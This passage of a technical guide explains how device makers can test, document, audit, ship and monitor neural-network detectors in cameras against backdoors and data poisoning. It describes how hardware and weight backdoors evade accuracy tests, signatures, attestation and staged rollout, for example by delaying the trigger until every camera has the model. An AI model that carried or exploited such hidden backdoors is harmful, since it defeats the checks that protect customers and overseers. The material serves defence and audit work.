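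The attack requires unusual access. Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker can change both the model and the design or manufacture of a custom chip. On a general-purpose accelerator, the attacker would also need to control the software that assigns the altered neurons to the altered circuits. They estimated the extra chip area and power using circuit-design software. They also note that researchers have not seen widespread incidents involving AI accelerators.

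The published circuits also read 32-bit floating-point numbers. The accelerators in many cameras handle only integers, so an attacker would have to redesign the circuit for them. That may not be difficult, since a circuit can easily detect an unusually high integer too.

In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, suggests inspecting finished chips for malicious circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Few camera makers could inspect silicon themselves. The maker of the press cameras could instead buy chips from two suppliers and use cameras with each kind of chip to monitor the same press. This helps only if the suppliers don't share the accelerator design or the factory.

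### Comparing the source model with the camera

The camera maker can test for many of these faults together by giving the same inputs to the source model and the finished camera. Dardini and colleagues say that a direct comparison of this kind could expose attacks that ordinary quality scores miss. For each chip, the test could work as follows:

1. The maker fixes the device build, firmware settings and decision rule that it intends to ship.
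2. It sends stored pictures directly to the model on the camera, and sends the same resized pixels to the source model on a computer.
3. It records the scores from both models and the final decisions, with the label for each picture.
4. It counts harmful disagreements, meaning pictures of people where the source model reports a person and the camera doesn't.
5. It repeats the test through the lens with printed patterns, by day and at night.

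Testing the original and converted models on the same stored images keeps the inputs identical, so any difference in their outputs comes from the conversion, the software or the chip. Testing with the device's camera adds the effects of light and the sensor but makes the two models harder to compare, so the maker should run both tests.

Comparing only accuracy scores can miss a serious fault. Suppose the source model and the camera's model are each right on 94% of 10,000 pictures. They could still disagree on 400, with the source model right on 200 of these and the camera's model right on the other 200. The 200 pictures that only the camera's model gets wrong could all show people in yellow raincoats.

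The floating-point copy with rounded weights helps to locate the cause. If it makes the same mistake as the camera, the rounding of the weights is probably responsible. If it agrees with the source model, the maker should check the compiler, the rounding of values between layers, and the chip. Even without an attack, a compiler can change results by reordering a calculation. In 32-bit floating point, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and 1 if it subtracts first.

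Many disagreements will have harmless causes, such as a score of 0.61 from one version of the model and 0.59 from the other when the alarm threshold is 0.6. The maker can correct these by adjusting the threshold or the calibration pictures. A score that drops from 0.98 to 0.03 is much more suspicious, especially if it happens whenever the same object appears.

A backdoor that survives compression produces the same wrong answer in the source model and the compressed one, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal it. The maker therefore also has to check the camera's answers against the labels, using test images that include any pattern the trigger search found in the source model.

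### What 30,000 matching answers can show

Suppose the maker tests 30,000 randomly chosen pictures of people and finds no harmful disagreement. If the true rate of harmful disagreement is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{30{,}000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{30{,}000} = 0.01\%$$

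The maker can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful disagreements is below about 0.01% for pictures of that kind. If it found one, the limit would rise to about 0.016%.

A rate of 0.01% could still matter across 200,000 cameras. If each camera processed 100 pictures of people a day, there would be up to 2,000 extra misses a day in total. The decision rule might prevent many of these from becoming missed alarms.

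The limit also depends on how the maker chose the pictures. If only 900 of them were taken at night, the limit for night pictures is about 0.33%, which is 33 times the limit for the full set. If the 30,000 pictures are frames from 300 short videos, many are near-copies, and the evidence they provide may be closer to that of 300 independent pictures, which would raise the limit to about 1%.

Like an ordinary accuracy test, this test cannot detect a trigger that appears in none of the pictures. Testing 300,000 pictures would lower the bound to 0.001% but would still miss such a trigger. A HAMLOCK circuit could also stay inactive until the chip has processed a set number of pictures, so a shorter test would miss it even if the trigger were included.

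The maker needs far fewer pictures to test a particular trigger. If it adds a suspected sticker to 300 varied pictures of people that both models otherwise handle correctly, and the camera still detects every person, it can be 95% confident that the sticker works less than 1% of the time in such pictures. A second batch of 30,000 pictures could test 100 suspected triggers this way, which seems more useful than testing another 30,000 ordinary pictures.

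The running time depends mostly on the chip. STMicroelectronics' detector would take about ten and a half minutes to process 30,000 pictures at 21 milliseconds each. It would take 15 hours on the chip without an accelerator, at 1.8 seconds each. Even the slower test can run overnight, so the maker can repeat it whenever the compiler, the calibration pictures or the firmware changes.

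## Judging the evidence before release: documents, audits and legal duties

The camera maker has hashes, relabelled pictures, scan results, device tests and statements from suppliers. Someone has to decide whether this evidence is enough to put the detector in 200,000 cameras. That person needs to know who checked each claim and how. The checks that are possible depend on what the suppliers let others see.

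### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

An auditor who receives only documents can check whether the claims are consistent with each other. Suppose the developer of the public image model writes that it made 90 passes over a million pictures in two hours on one processor. That is 12,500 pictures a second. If the processor handles only about 2,500 a second, the training would have taken ten hours, so something in the account is wrong. This check won't catch a supplier who does the same calculation first and invents an account with consistent figures.

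An auditor who can send pictures to the model can repeat the accuracy test. If the supplier claims 94% and the auditor measures 91% on 2,000 comparable pictures, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the sampling error is about half a point. The auditor should run this test on a camera picked at random from the warehouse, because the supplier could otherwise answer the queries with a better model than the one it ships.

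An auditor with access to the weights can compare hashes, look for undeclared parent models and run gradient-based searches for backdoor triggers. The weights do not list the training images, so the auditor also needs the data and the training logs to find out whether a mislabelled batch went into the model.

The auditor also has to ask where the developer's random numbers came from, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be hidden in them.

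The camera maker has full access to its own fine-tuning, has the weights of the public image model, and can only query the doorbell's face module. An audit report that marks all three as checked in the same way would be misleading.

### The camera's bill of materials, field by field

CycloneDX and SPDX are the dominant formats for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). CycloneDX 1.7 became the second edition of Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has an AI profile in version 3.0.1. SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only.

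| Entry for the camera | CycloneDX field | SPDX field | What an auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the device build | hashes | verifiedUsing | All of it, by hashing the file from a camera |
| Public image model and its revision | purl, version | packageUrl, packageVersion | All of it, if somebody kept that revision |
| Who made the public model | manufacturer | originatedBy | The signer's identity, if there is a signature and a trusted key |
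| Parent of the public model | pedigree: ancestors | ancestorOf | Supplier's word, though the weights may contradict it |
| The million public images | modelCard: datasets | trainedOn | That the dataset exists; its use in training is the supplier's word |
| The maker's 50,000 pictures | modelCard: datasets | trainedOn | All of it, from the stored copy and the maker's own logs |
| How the contractor labelled them | dataset description | dataCollectionProcess | Only the pictures that someone else relabels |
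| How the developer trained the model | modelCard: approach | informationAboutTraining | Supplier's word without logs |
| Accuracy | quantitativeAnalysis | metric | All of it, by repeating the test |
| Alarm threshold | properties | metricDecisionThreshold | All of it, from the firmware |
| Converter and compiler | formulation | usesTool | All of it, if a second conversion gives the same file |
| Known limitations | considerations | limitation | Each listed item, but never that the list is complete |

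The entries that matter most for assessing backdoor risk, the parent model and the training data, rest on the supplier's word. A file can conform to SPDX's *AI* profile without naming either, because both of the profile's conformance rules concern licences. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field accepts any text, so "trained on images" would be a valid entry.

A complete file can also be wrong. The worked example in OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* labels the language model Qwen-7B as "supervised". The model's pretraining better fits the guide's own definition of self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts parts of its data from other parts. Another example names a Llama model as the parent of a fine-tuned one but gives no revision, so a reader can't tell which version to check. Since specialists made these mistakes, busy suppliers probably will too.

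The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for these documents in May. The voluntary list has seven groups of entries, covering the document itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. If the writer can't access a model file to hash it, the working group wants the entry to read "unknown". That is also a good rule for other gaps in the camera's documentation.

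The author must state whether the document describes the software before, during or after the build, which is especially important for an embedded device. A list made before the build describes the source model, so the camera maker should make its list from the finished firmware, with a separate device build for each chip. The maker should also add accuracy for each class, because the group's examples of operational performance are measures such as uptime and latency.

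CycloneDX 2.0 would attach an author, method, confidence level and evidence to each claim, so one file could hold both a supplier's statement and an auditor's contrary finding. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces the release for autumn 2026. Until tools support it, the device maker can add its own column recording who checked each claim.

### Why retraining rarely settles a dispute

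The obvious way to check a supplier's account is to train the model again from the same data and compare the results. This is practical for a small image model (ten hours in the example above), but the computing required grows quickly with model size and the amount of training data. Training a 13-billion-parameter language model on 260 billion tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, or roughly 14,000 hours on one accelerator that sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

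The second run will probably not produce the same weights. The order of the pictures, the random starting weights and the software versions all have to match. Even then, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different sums. If the two runs differ by $d_0$ after the first step, and each later step magnifies the difference by a small fraction $g$, then after $n$ steps

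$$d_n = d_0(1+g)^n$$

If $d_0$ is one part in ten million, $g$ is 0.001 and training takes 16,000 steps, the difference grows to about 0.9. Real training doesn't magnify errors this evenly, but the runs can easily end up far apart.

The auditor can then only compare how the models behave. Two models trained on different data could both score 94%, and Khan and Abusaqer's poisoned classifier scored slightly better than the clean one. A retrained model with similar accuracy supports the supplier's general account, but it can't rule out a hundred extra images in the original training data.

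### Proofs of training and attested pipelines

Several methods try to show how a developer produced a set of weights without requiring the auditor to accept an approximate match at the end.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues have the developer save the weights at regular intervals and record which data it used in between. The auditor starts from one saved point $W_i$, repeats the steps to the next one, and accepts the result $W'_{i+1}$ if

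$$\lVert W'_{i+1} - W_{i+1} \rVert \le \delta$$

Each stretch is short, so the original run and the auditor's repeat have little time to drift apart. However, a cheat can hide changes within the allowance $\delta$. Fang and colleagues showed in 2023 how to forge such records. An auditor who checks only a sample can also miss a false stretch. If one of 100 stretches is false and the auditor repeats ten at random, the chance of picking it is 10%.

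Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, remove the need to allow for differences between hardware. The developer calculates at higher precision, rounds the results and records the direction of rounding whenever a number lies close to a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different graphics processor can then use the recorded directions to get identical weights. This worked for ResNet-50 and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on three types of NVIDIA processor. The auditor still has to repeat the whole training run.

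An auditor who has a cryptographic proof can skip that run. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proves that certain weights result from running a stated training procedure on data the developer has committed to, without revealing the data. For a network with ten million parameters and 16 images per step, the proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, but generating it takes 15 minutes per training step. One pass over the camera maker's 50,000 images is 3,125 steps, which would take about 33 days to prove. One pass over the million public images would take nearly two years. The camera's detector has a tenth as many parameters, which might make it practical to prove its fine-tuning, but nobody is likely to prove the pretraining this way.

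In an attested pipeline, the developer trains the model inside a protected part of a processor, which signs a report identifying the code it loaded. That code can add hashes of the data and the finished weights to the report. The NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves of this kind for processing data. Attestation adds little computation compared with a cryptographic proof. A protected accelerator with 80 GB of memory can fine-tune models with billions of parameters.

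The auditor has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the signing keys of such processors using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory. This is a problem for audits because the developer who might want to cheat often owns the machine.

| Method | What it shows | Main cost | Size shown |
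|---|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoints | Sampled stretches of training are approximately as recorded | Storage and partial reruns | Image networks up to ResNet-50 |
| Exact replay | The recorded data and code give these exact weights | A full second run | 117 million parameters |
| Cryptographic proof | The same, without revealing the data | 15 minutes per step | Ten million parameters |
| Attested hardware | A protected machine ran the named code | Special hardware, and trust in it | Billions of parameters are practical |

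With any of these methods, a developer who trains honestly on poisoned pictures still gets a valid proof. But the proof ties the weights to a particular dataset, which makes it worthwhile for the camera maker to check that dataset. Few public models come with such a proof. The maker can realistically ask for an attested pipeline when it pays a supplier for a custom model, and keep full logs of its own fine-tuning.

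### Contract terms worth negotiating

The doorbell maker has to rely on a contract for the face module. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests writing audit rights, continuity requirements and the division of responsibilities into agreements with AI suppliers.

A change notice should cover new weights, training data, converters and subcontractors, because a supplier might not think of a recompiled file as a new model. The maker could ask for 60 days' notice, the new file's hash, and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

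The contract needs to specify the level of audit access, because "reasonable cooperation" could mean only a questionnaire. A supplier that won't hand over its weights may agree to let an independent laboratory examine them on its premises. In that case, the contract should state who pays and what the laboratory may report.

The supplier should keep a snapshot of the training data, logs and saved weights for as long as the product is in use. The cost of storage is a weak reason to refuse, since a million pictures of 100 KB each take up 100 GB, which costs about $240 over ten years at two cents per gigabyte a month. Privacy law is a better reason, since people may be entitled to have their pictures deleted. In that case, the supplier can delete the pictures and record the deletion.

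The contract should require the supplier to give warning within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, of suspecting tampering, and to name the affected versions. A supplier that waits for proof could leave 60,000 doorbells exposed for weeks.

None of this helps with the public image model. Its developer probably offers it free, under a licence that disclaims all liability, and has no reason to sign anything. The maker has to rely on its own tests instead, or pay for a model from a supplier that will accept these terms.

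### What the official guidance asks for

The Australian-led guidance expanded its advice on suppliers between editions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), published in October, advised organisations to put security into contracts and prioritise critical suppliers. The March 2026 revision adds due diligence on vendors, incident reporting by direct and indirect suppliers, and verification of their software. It also advises organisations to require and maintain an AIBOM, and to keep a register of tested and approved model versions.

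The October edition put the share of organisations hit by data poisoning at around 25%, which is consistent with the 26% in the survey that IO commissioned. The March edition replaced this figure with "several organisations", which is vaguer but easier to defend.

Both editions list compression among the techniques that can disrupt malicious changes to a model. Hong and colleagues found that compression can also activate a backdoor, so this recommendation needs care on embedded devices.

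The US-led guidance that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025 concentrates on data. They recommend that an organisation digitally sign a dataset on receiving it, have each person sign the changes they make, and keep the history in a record that nobody can rewrite. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they advise the team to stop and audit it. They also recommend signature methods expected to withstand quantum computers, which is sensible for a camera that may stay in use for ten years.

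For pretrained models, the agencies suggest having the provider formally certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this promise, because a provider that never checked the data can sign it truthfully. Asking for the provider's filtering methods, along with test results as evidence that they work, is more useful.

All of this is advice, but buyers can make parts of it binding through their contracts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* encourages them to request component lists for AI software, as they would for any other software.

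### What the law already requires

The EU Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products that connect to a device or network, including the cameras. Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free ones. Annex I requires a machine-readable software bill of materials covering at least the top-level dependencies. Annex I doesn't mention weights or datasets, so a manufacturer could arguably comply with a list that includes the inference library but omits the model and its training data. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

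The reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar early deadlines.

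A backdoor in the weights seems to fit the Act's definition of a vulnerability, which is any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The 24-hour clock starts only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the weakness, so a suspicious result from a trigger search wouldn't start it alone. Footage of a burglar walking past the camera in the attacker's jacket might be enough evidence.

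The EU AI Act is more explicit about models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components. Article 25 requires the provider of such a system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of the public image model would therefore probably not need such an agreement with the camera maker.

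An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. A yard camera that detects people without identifying them is probably not high-risk. The doorbell's face recognition and the press camera might be high-risk, and the maker should get legal advice on both before designing the audit.

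Vehicles fall under a separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to show an approval authority how they manage cyber risks from suppliers. It sets no test for backdoors, so the authority mostly judges whether the manufacturer has a credible process and has applied it to the vehicle type under review.

In the United States, the maker of a heart monitor that can connect to the internet falls under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Its application to the Food and Drug Administration must include a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale and a bill of materials for commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The section has no separate entry for training data, but if a manufacturer includes the pretrained model and its datasets anyway, the reviewer can question them.

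### Excluding suppliers by country

Some rules ban a component because of who made it, rather than requiring better evidence about it. The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, in force since March 2025, prohibits the import or sale of passenger vehicles with certain software for external communications or automated driving from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030.

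The rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and kept the changes private. It defines open-source software by its human-readable source code. It isn't clear whether published weights qualify, so a carmaker that privately fine-tunes a Chinese open model for automated driving shouldn't assume that they do.

The best case for excluding a supplier starts with the limits of testing. A scan can miss a backdoor planted by a capable state, and a clean result doesn't cover later updates. If a government can order the supplier to change an update, the supplier's honesty and good test scores offer little protection. Exclusion also addresses dependence on the supplier, a risk that testing its parts would not reveal. Tzoumas describes how Chinese companies cut back sales of drones and parts to Ukraine in 2023, when Ukraine was losing an estimated 10,000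 drones a month.

The best argument for testing is that a model's origin is a poor predictor of particular faults. Outsiders can poison a trusted developer's data through expired domains or tamper with its software, as happened at Ultralytics. A ban based on origin doesn't prevent these attacks or detect honest labelling errors, and it may push a manufacturer from a well-documented model to an obscure one. It is also hard to apply to models derived from a banned one, because the documentation for most models on Hugging Face doesn't name a parent model.

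The two approaches work best on different risks. Origin affects the prior probability of a deliberate backdoor, and if that prior is 5%, a model that passes the scan still has about a 1% chance of containing one. This remaining risk is a strong reason to exclude a supplier from vehicles or press cameras, especially if the supplier keeps control of updates. The case for a ban is much weaker for a fixed set of open weights that the device maker retrains, tests and signs itself. Products from approved countries still need the same tests.

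### The release decision for the yard camera

Suppose the public image model's developer says that it trained from random weights, and the camera maker has finished its checks. It holds this evidence:

- a valid developer signature on a weights-only file, checked with a key from a separate source;
- hashes, full relabelling and training logs for its own 50,000 pictures;
- a trigger search on the source model that found nothing unusual compared with clean detectors;
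- tests of all three device builds, each with 30,000 pictures of people and no harmful disagreement;
- a check of the rounded weights on two of the three chips;
- an AIBOM made from the finished firmware.

This evidence is missing:

- any inspection of the million public images, or proof that the developer used only those;
- confirmation that the public model has no parent, beyond a failure to find one among the models compared;
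- readable weights from the third chip's compiler;
- enough night pictures, since 900 leave room for a disagreement rate of up to 0.33%;
- any promise from the developer to report a problem.

The maker should collect 3,000 night pictures before release, since this is easy to do and would lower the limit to 0.1% if there is no harmful disagreement. It should also hold back the cameras with the third chip until the supplier provides the rounded weights or an independent conversion gives matching results.

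The cameras with the other two chips can ship. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of a backdoor after the clean scan is 0.02% to 0.1%. Across all 200,000 cameras, that averages 40 to 200 compromised devices, although the actual number would probably be zero or nearly all. The maker accepts this risk because a missed person in a yard rarely causes serious harm, a "no person" result never switches off an alarm by itself, and a tested replacement model is ready.

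A named manager who doesn't run the tests should sign the decision, with the list of missing evidence attached. The approval covers only the device builds whose hashes it lists, and it lapses if the weights, compiler, firmware or alarm threshold changes. It doesn't extend to the 3,000 press cameras, where the unconfirmed ancestry alone is reason enough to wait.

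## Installing, monitoring and withdrawing models on devices in the field

Once the camera maker approves a device build, it has to install the file on customers' cameras. It must also be able to replace the file later, since someone may find a fault in the public image model. The figures here assume that the build for the third chip has since passed its tests and that all 200,000 yard cameras are in use.

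### From the release server to the camera

SUIT (Software Updates for the Internet of Things) is an update design for small devices from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, by Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, describes its parts. A server stores the files, and a status tracker notifies devices of new versions and records which devices have installed them. On the device, one program downloads the update. The bootloader, a small program that runs first after a restart, then selects what to start.

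Every update comes with a manifest, which in SUIT holds installation instructions as well as hashes. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest*, set out the order of the checks. On the camera, they would run like this:

1. The camera verifies the manifest's signature with a key that the maker installed at the factory.
2. It checks that the update is for this maker and this type of camera.
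3. It downloads the device build and stores it.
4. It computes the build's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.
5. At every start, the bootloader repeats the signature, device and hash checks before it runs anything.

Step 2 stops a camera from installing a build made for another chip. Step 5 is secure boot. Verifying a signature takes a lot of energy on a small chip, so the bootloader can do it once and then add its own authentication code, which takes less energy to check. This works only if the chip can keep the code's key secret.

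The IESG, which approves these standards, has accepted the SUIT manifest as a Proposed Standard. But the June 2026 text is still a draft, so a maker should record which version its cameras support.

SUIT can update code and data separately, so the maker can send a new 0.9 MB detector without resending the rest of the firmware. The maker should send the alarm threshold with the detector. If the old model gave most people a score of 0.7 and the new one gives them 0.5, a camera that keeps the old threshold of 0.6 will miss them. SUIT lets the maker declare that the two belong together, so that the camera updates both.

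### Checking the model when it loads

Device makers usually compile a microcontroller's model into the same firmware image as the rest of its software, so secure boot checks the model too. A camera that runs Linux often loads the model from a separate file after booting. Secure boot may then check only the operating system, and an intruder who can write to the camera's storage could replace the model.

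The program that loads the model therefore has to check it too. It should copy the file into memory and then hash that copy, because an intruder could otherwise replace the file between the check and the loading. This doesn't help if the intruder can also change the loading program.

### Old versions and blocked updates

A build that the maker has withdrawn still has a valid signature, so an attacker could try to reinstall it. To prevent this, each SUIT manifest has a sequence number that rises with every release, and the device rejects any manifest with a lower number than its current one.

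A recovery feature can undo some of this protection. If the newest version crashes, SUIT allows the device to start the next newest one. This is useful after an ordinary bug, but if the maker has just replaced a backdoored model, the next newest version is the backdoored one. The maker should have the camera erase the old model once the new one has started properly. For emergencies, the camera can keep a recovery image that contains no detector and can only fetch an update.

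An attacker who controls the camera's connection can also hide an update. The sequence number doesn't help, because the camera never sees the higher one. Uptane, a security design for vehicle software, uses expiry dates to address this. Its guidance suggests that the signed list of updates for a vehicle should expire after about a day, so a vehicle that can't get a fresh list can detect that something is wrong. The vehicle needs a trustworthy clock to check the expiry date, and the guidance advises against taking the time from GPS because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals.

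Uptane also divides the power to release software between two servers. People approve files for the Image repository and sign its lists with keys kept offline. The Director repository chooses files for each vehicle and signs automatically, with keys that must stay online. A controller that does full verification checks both repositories, so an attacker who breaks into the Director can choose a bad combination of approved files but can't add an unapproved file.

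Some controllers in a car are too weak to do full verification, so they check only the Director's signature. An attacker with the Director's key and a way to send data inside the vehicle could make them install malicious software. The Uptane standard doesn't allow over-the-air updates for controllers that can't do even this partial check.

The camera maker could divide the work in the same way, using an automatic server to choose a build for each camera and an offline key to approve each build. For the press cameras, it could also require the factory's signature, because Moran and colleagues' architecture allows a device to require signatures from both its operator and the author.

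### What a camera can prove about itself

Attestation, a signed report of what a device is running, lets the maker check a camera remotely. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, by Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, describes a format for these reports on chips with a protected area. The maker sends a random number, and the chip signs a reply that contains this number and the hash and signer of each piece of software loaded at startup. An intruder can't replay an old reply, because the number would be wrong.

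The standard reply covers only the early stages of startup. If the camera's program loads the model from a file later, the reply won't include the model unless the maker adds an entry for it.

The report also covers only what the camera has installed, so malware could still fake the result. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that closes this gap on a microcontroller. The chip's protected area typically has only tens of kilobytes of memory, too little for most models, so the prototype runs the model in ordinary memory while a small protected program keeps other software away from it. The prototype then signs a proof that ties the answer to the request, the code and the model. This added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, which implies a total run time of about 1.2 seconds. The design doesn't cover physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply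 to cause errors.

*AttestLLM* (2025) describes repeated checks on language models with billions of parameters, which run on larger processors. A protected program checks for a watermark in the model's layers at set intervals and resets the device if it fails the check. Checking is simpler on a camera, which can hash its whole detection model.

| Control | Microcontroller | Camera running Linux |
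|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Practical | Practical |
| Secure boot | Covers a model inside the firmware image | Needs a separate check for a model file |
| Spare copy of the firmware | Roughly halves the space for each version | Usually room for several |
| Uptane's full verification | Too heavy for some chips | Practical |
| Attestation at startup | Needs a chip with a protected area | Needs a chip with a protected area |
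| Proof of each result | Research prototype | Possible, though a yard camera hardly needs it |

The code for handling signed updates takes up little space. *TinyML Security* (2024) reports that one SUIT implementation needs about 55 KB, including the network and cryptography code. On a board with 1 MB of flash storage, keeping a spare copy of the image is the bigger problem, because two complete images can be at most 512 KB each.

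Sensors that harvest their own power may lose it during an update. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) compares two ways of updating them. One has to collect a whole block of code again after each interruption, and it never finished with a 10-millifarad capacitor. The other saves its progress and finished in about 1.35 seconds.

### A backdoored model passes all of these checks

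The camera maker could unknowingly approve a backdoored detector. The detector's signature would be valid and its hash would match the manifest, so the bootloader would start it. Attestation would then report the hash that the maker expects. Kiri and colleagues' proof would show only that the approved model output "no person", and their design assumes that the model's supplier is trustworthy.

A good update system makes this mistake worse, because it can put the backdoor on every connected camera overnight. The maker can limit the damage by releasing the build in stages.

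### Staged release

If a fault shows in a share $p$ of cameras each week, and $n$ cameras run the new build for $t$ weeks, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^{nt}$$

This assumes that cameras fail independently and at a steady rate.

| Cameras in the trial | 1 in 1,000 each week, after one week | 1 in 1,000, after two weeks | 1 in 10,000, after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 18% | 1% |
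| 2,000 | 86% | 98% | 18% |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

A two-week trial on 2,000 cameras is a sensible first stage. Without it, a fault in one camera per thousand would affect about 200 customers in the first week.

Somebody also has to notice the fault and report it. If owners report only 30% of cases, the chance of hearing about it from 2,000 cameras in a week drops from 86% to 45%. The trial also needs enough cameras of each kind. If the fault affects only one chip and 200 of the trial cameras have it, the chance of hearing about it is 18%, even if owners report every case. A one-week trial won't reveal a program that runs out of memory after a month, or a detector that fails in snow if it doesn't snow that week.

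A fault in the new build is harder to detect when the old build sometimes has the same fault. Suppose the new build doubles the rate from one case a week per 2,000 cameras to two. In a one-week trial on 2,000 cameras, the old rate would produce two or more cases about 26% of the time, so two reports are weak evidence that the new build is worse. With 20,000 cameras, the maker would expect 20 cases instead of 10, and the old rate would produce 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. It makes sense to choose the trial cameras at random and compare them with others that still run the old build.

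A backdoor whose trigger nobody uses during the trial has $p = 0$, so the formula gives a zero chance of seeing it, however many cameras take part. An attacker who wants to reach all 200,000 cameras has good reason to wait until they all have the model before using the trigger. Staging can still limit the harm if news of the backdoor happens to arrive during the trial, when only 2,000 cameras have the model.

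For an urgent security fix, each day of trial also leaves the other cameras exposed. The maker could shorten the first stage to one day, but would then have only about a 25% chance of seeing a fault that affects one camera per thousand each week. Missing such a fault may be an acceptable risk if the cameras can recover from a bad update by themselves. In late 2025, the IESG was considering a SUIT extension that gives makers and operators finer control over the distribution and installation of updates.

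### Monitoring devices that store little and connect rarely

The maker can see that something has changed without receiving pictures from the camera. Every hour, the camera can count how many of the model's scores fall into each of ten ranges. At two bytes per count, that takes 480 bytes a day, so a month of records fits in about 14 KB. When the space runs out, the camera can overwrite the oldest day, but it should store restarts and failed checks separately so that newer routine records don't overwrite them.

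*Device management and network connectivity as missing elements in TinyML landscape* (2023) describes a sensor that classified its own movements and reported unusual ones. Engineers worked out from the reported values that the sensor was moving up and down, a movement the model had not been trained to recognize. They recorded this movement in the laboratory and retrained the model, which they could then send out as new firmware.

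Camera counts are harder to interpret. A common measure of change compares the expected share $e_i$ of scores in each range with the actual share $a_i$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Many users of the population stability index (PSI) ignore values below 0.1. Suppose 90% of a camera's scores are normally low, 2% are in the middle and 8% are high, and after an update the shares are 95%, 2% and 3%. The index is only about 0.05, although the share of high scores has fallen by more than half. The maker should therefore monitor the rate of detections directly. It should compare cameras in the same region and season, because fewer people walk through yards in winter.

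The camera can also test itself every day by generating a few artificial pictures from a stored number, running them through the model and comparing the scores with those recorded at release. On the same chip, an integer model should normally give exactly the same scores. A mismatch suggests damaged memory or the wrong build, but a backdoored model also passes this test.

Failures to detect people are the hardest errors to monitor, because a camera that reports an empty yard creates no alert to check. A camera with a cheap infrared motion sensor can save a small picture whenever the sensor detects moving warmth but the model outputs "no person", up to perhaps five pictures a day. Most of the pictures will show cats, but this is one of the few ways to monitor the camera that could catch somebody using a trigger. The pictures may also show neighbours and children, so the maker needs the owner's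 permission to collect them.

### Limits outside the model

Plausibility checks compare the model's answers with what is physically possible. If the model has detected a person for ten frames and then stops detecting them in the middle of an open yard, the program can keep the alarm on. This could catch someone who uncovers a trigger halfway across the yard, but not someone whose trigger is visible from the start.

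A second sensor protects better if it doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the press camera normally misses one hand in 1,000 and a light curtain, which stops the press when something breaks a beam, misses one in 10,000. If their failures are independent, together they miss one hand in ten million. With a trigger in view, the camera misses every hand, and the combined rate rises to one in 10,000. The factory should therefore make sure the light curtain is safe enough by itself.

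The maker can also restrict which actions the model can trigger. The press camera should be able to stop the press but never start it, and a separate controller should enforce this. A pump's vibration model can trigger a maintenance request, while the pump shuts down at a fixed vibration limit regardless of the model's output.

Stopping isn't always safe. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because its model falsely detects a pedestrian can cause a crash. Its designers have to limit false braking as well as failures to brake. They might require radar to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes hard at high speed. The car would then depend more on radar to detect real pedestrians, so no single rule removes the risk.

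Every product also needs a fallback that works without the suspect model. The yard camera can raise an alarm on any movement, and the press can require the operator to hold down two buttons placed out of reach of the moving parts. Fallbacks have drawbacks, though. For example, if the camera sends 20 false alarms a day, its owner will probably turn it off within a week.

### When an upstream component turns out to be compromised

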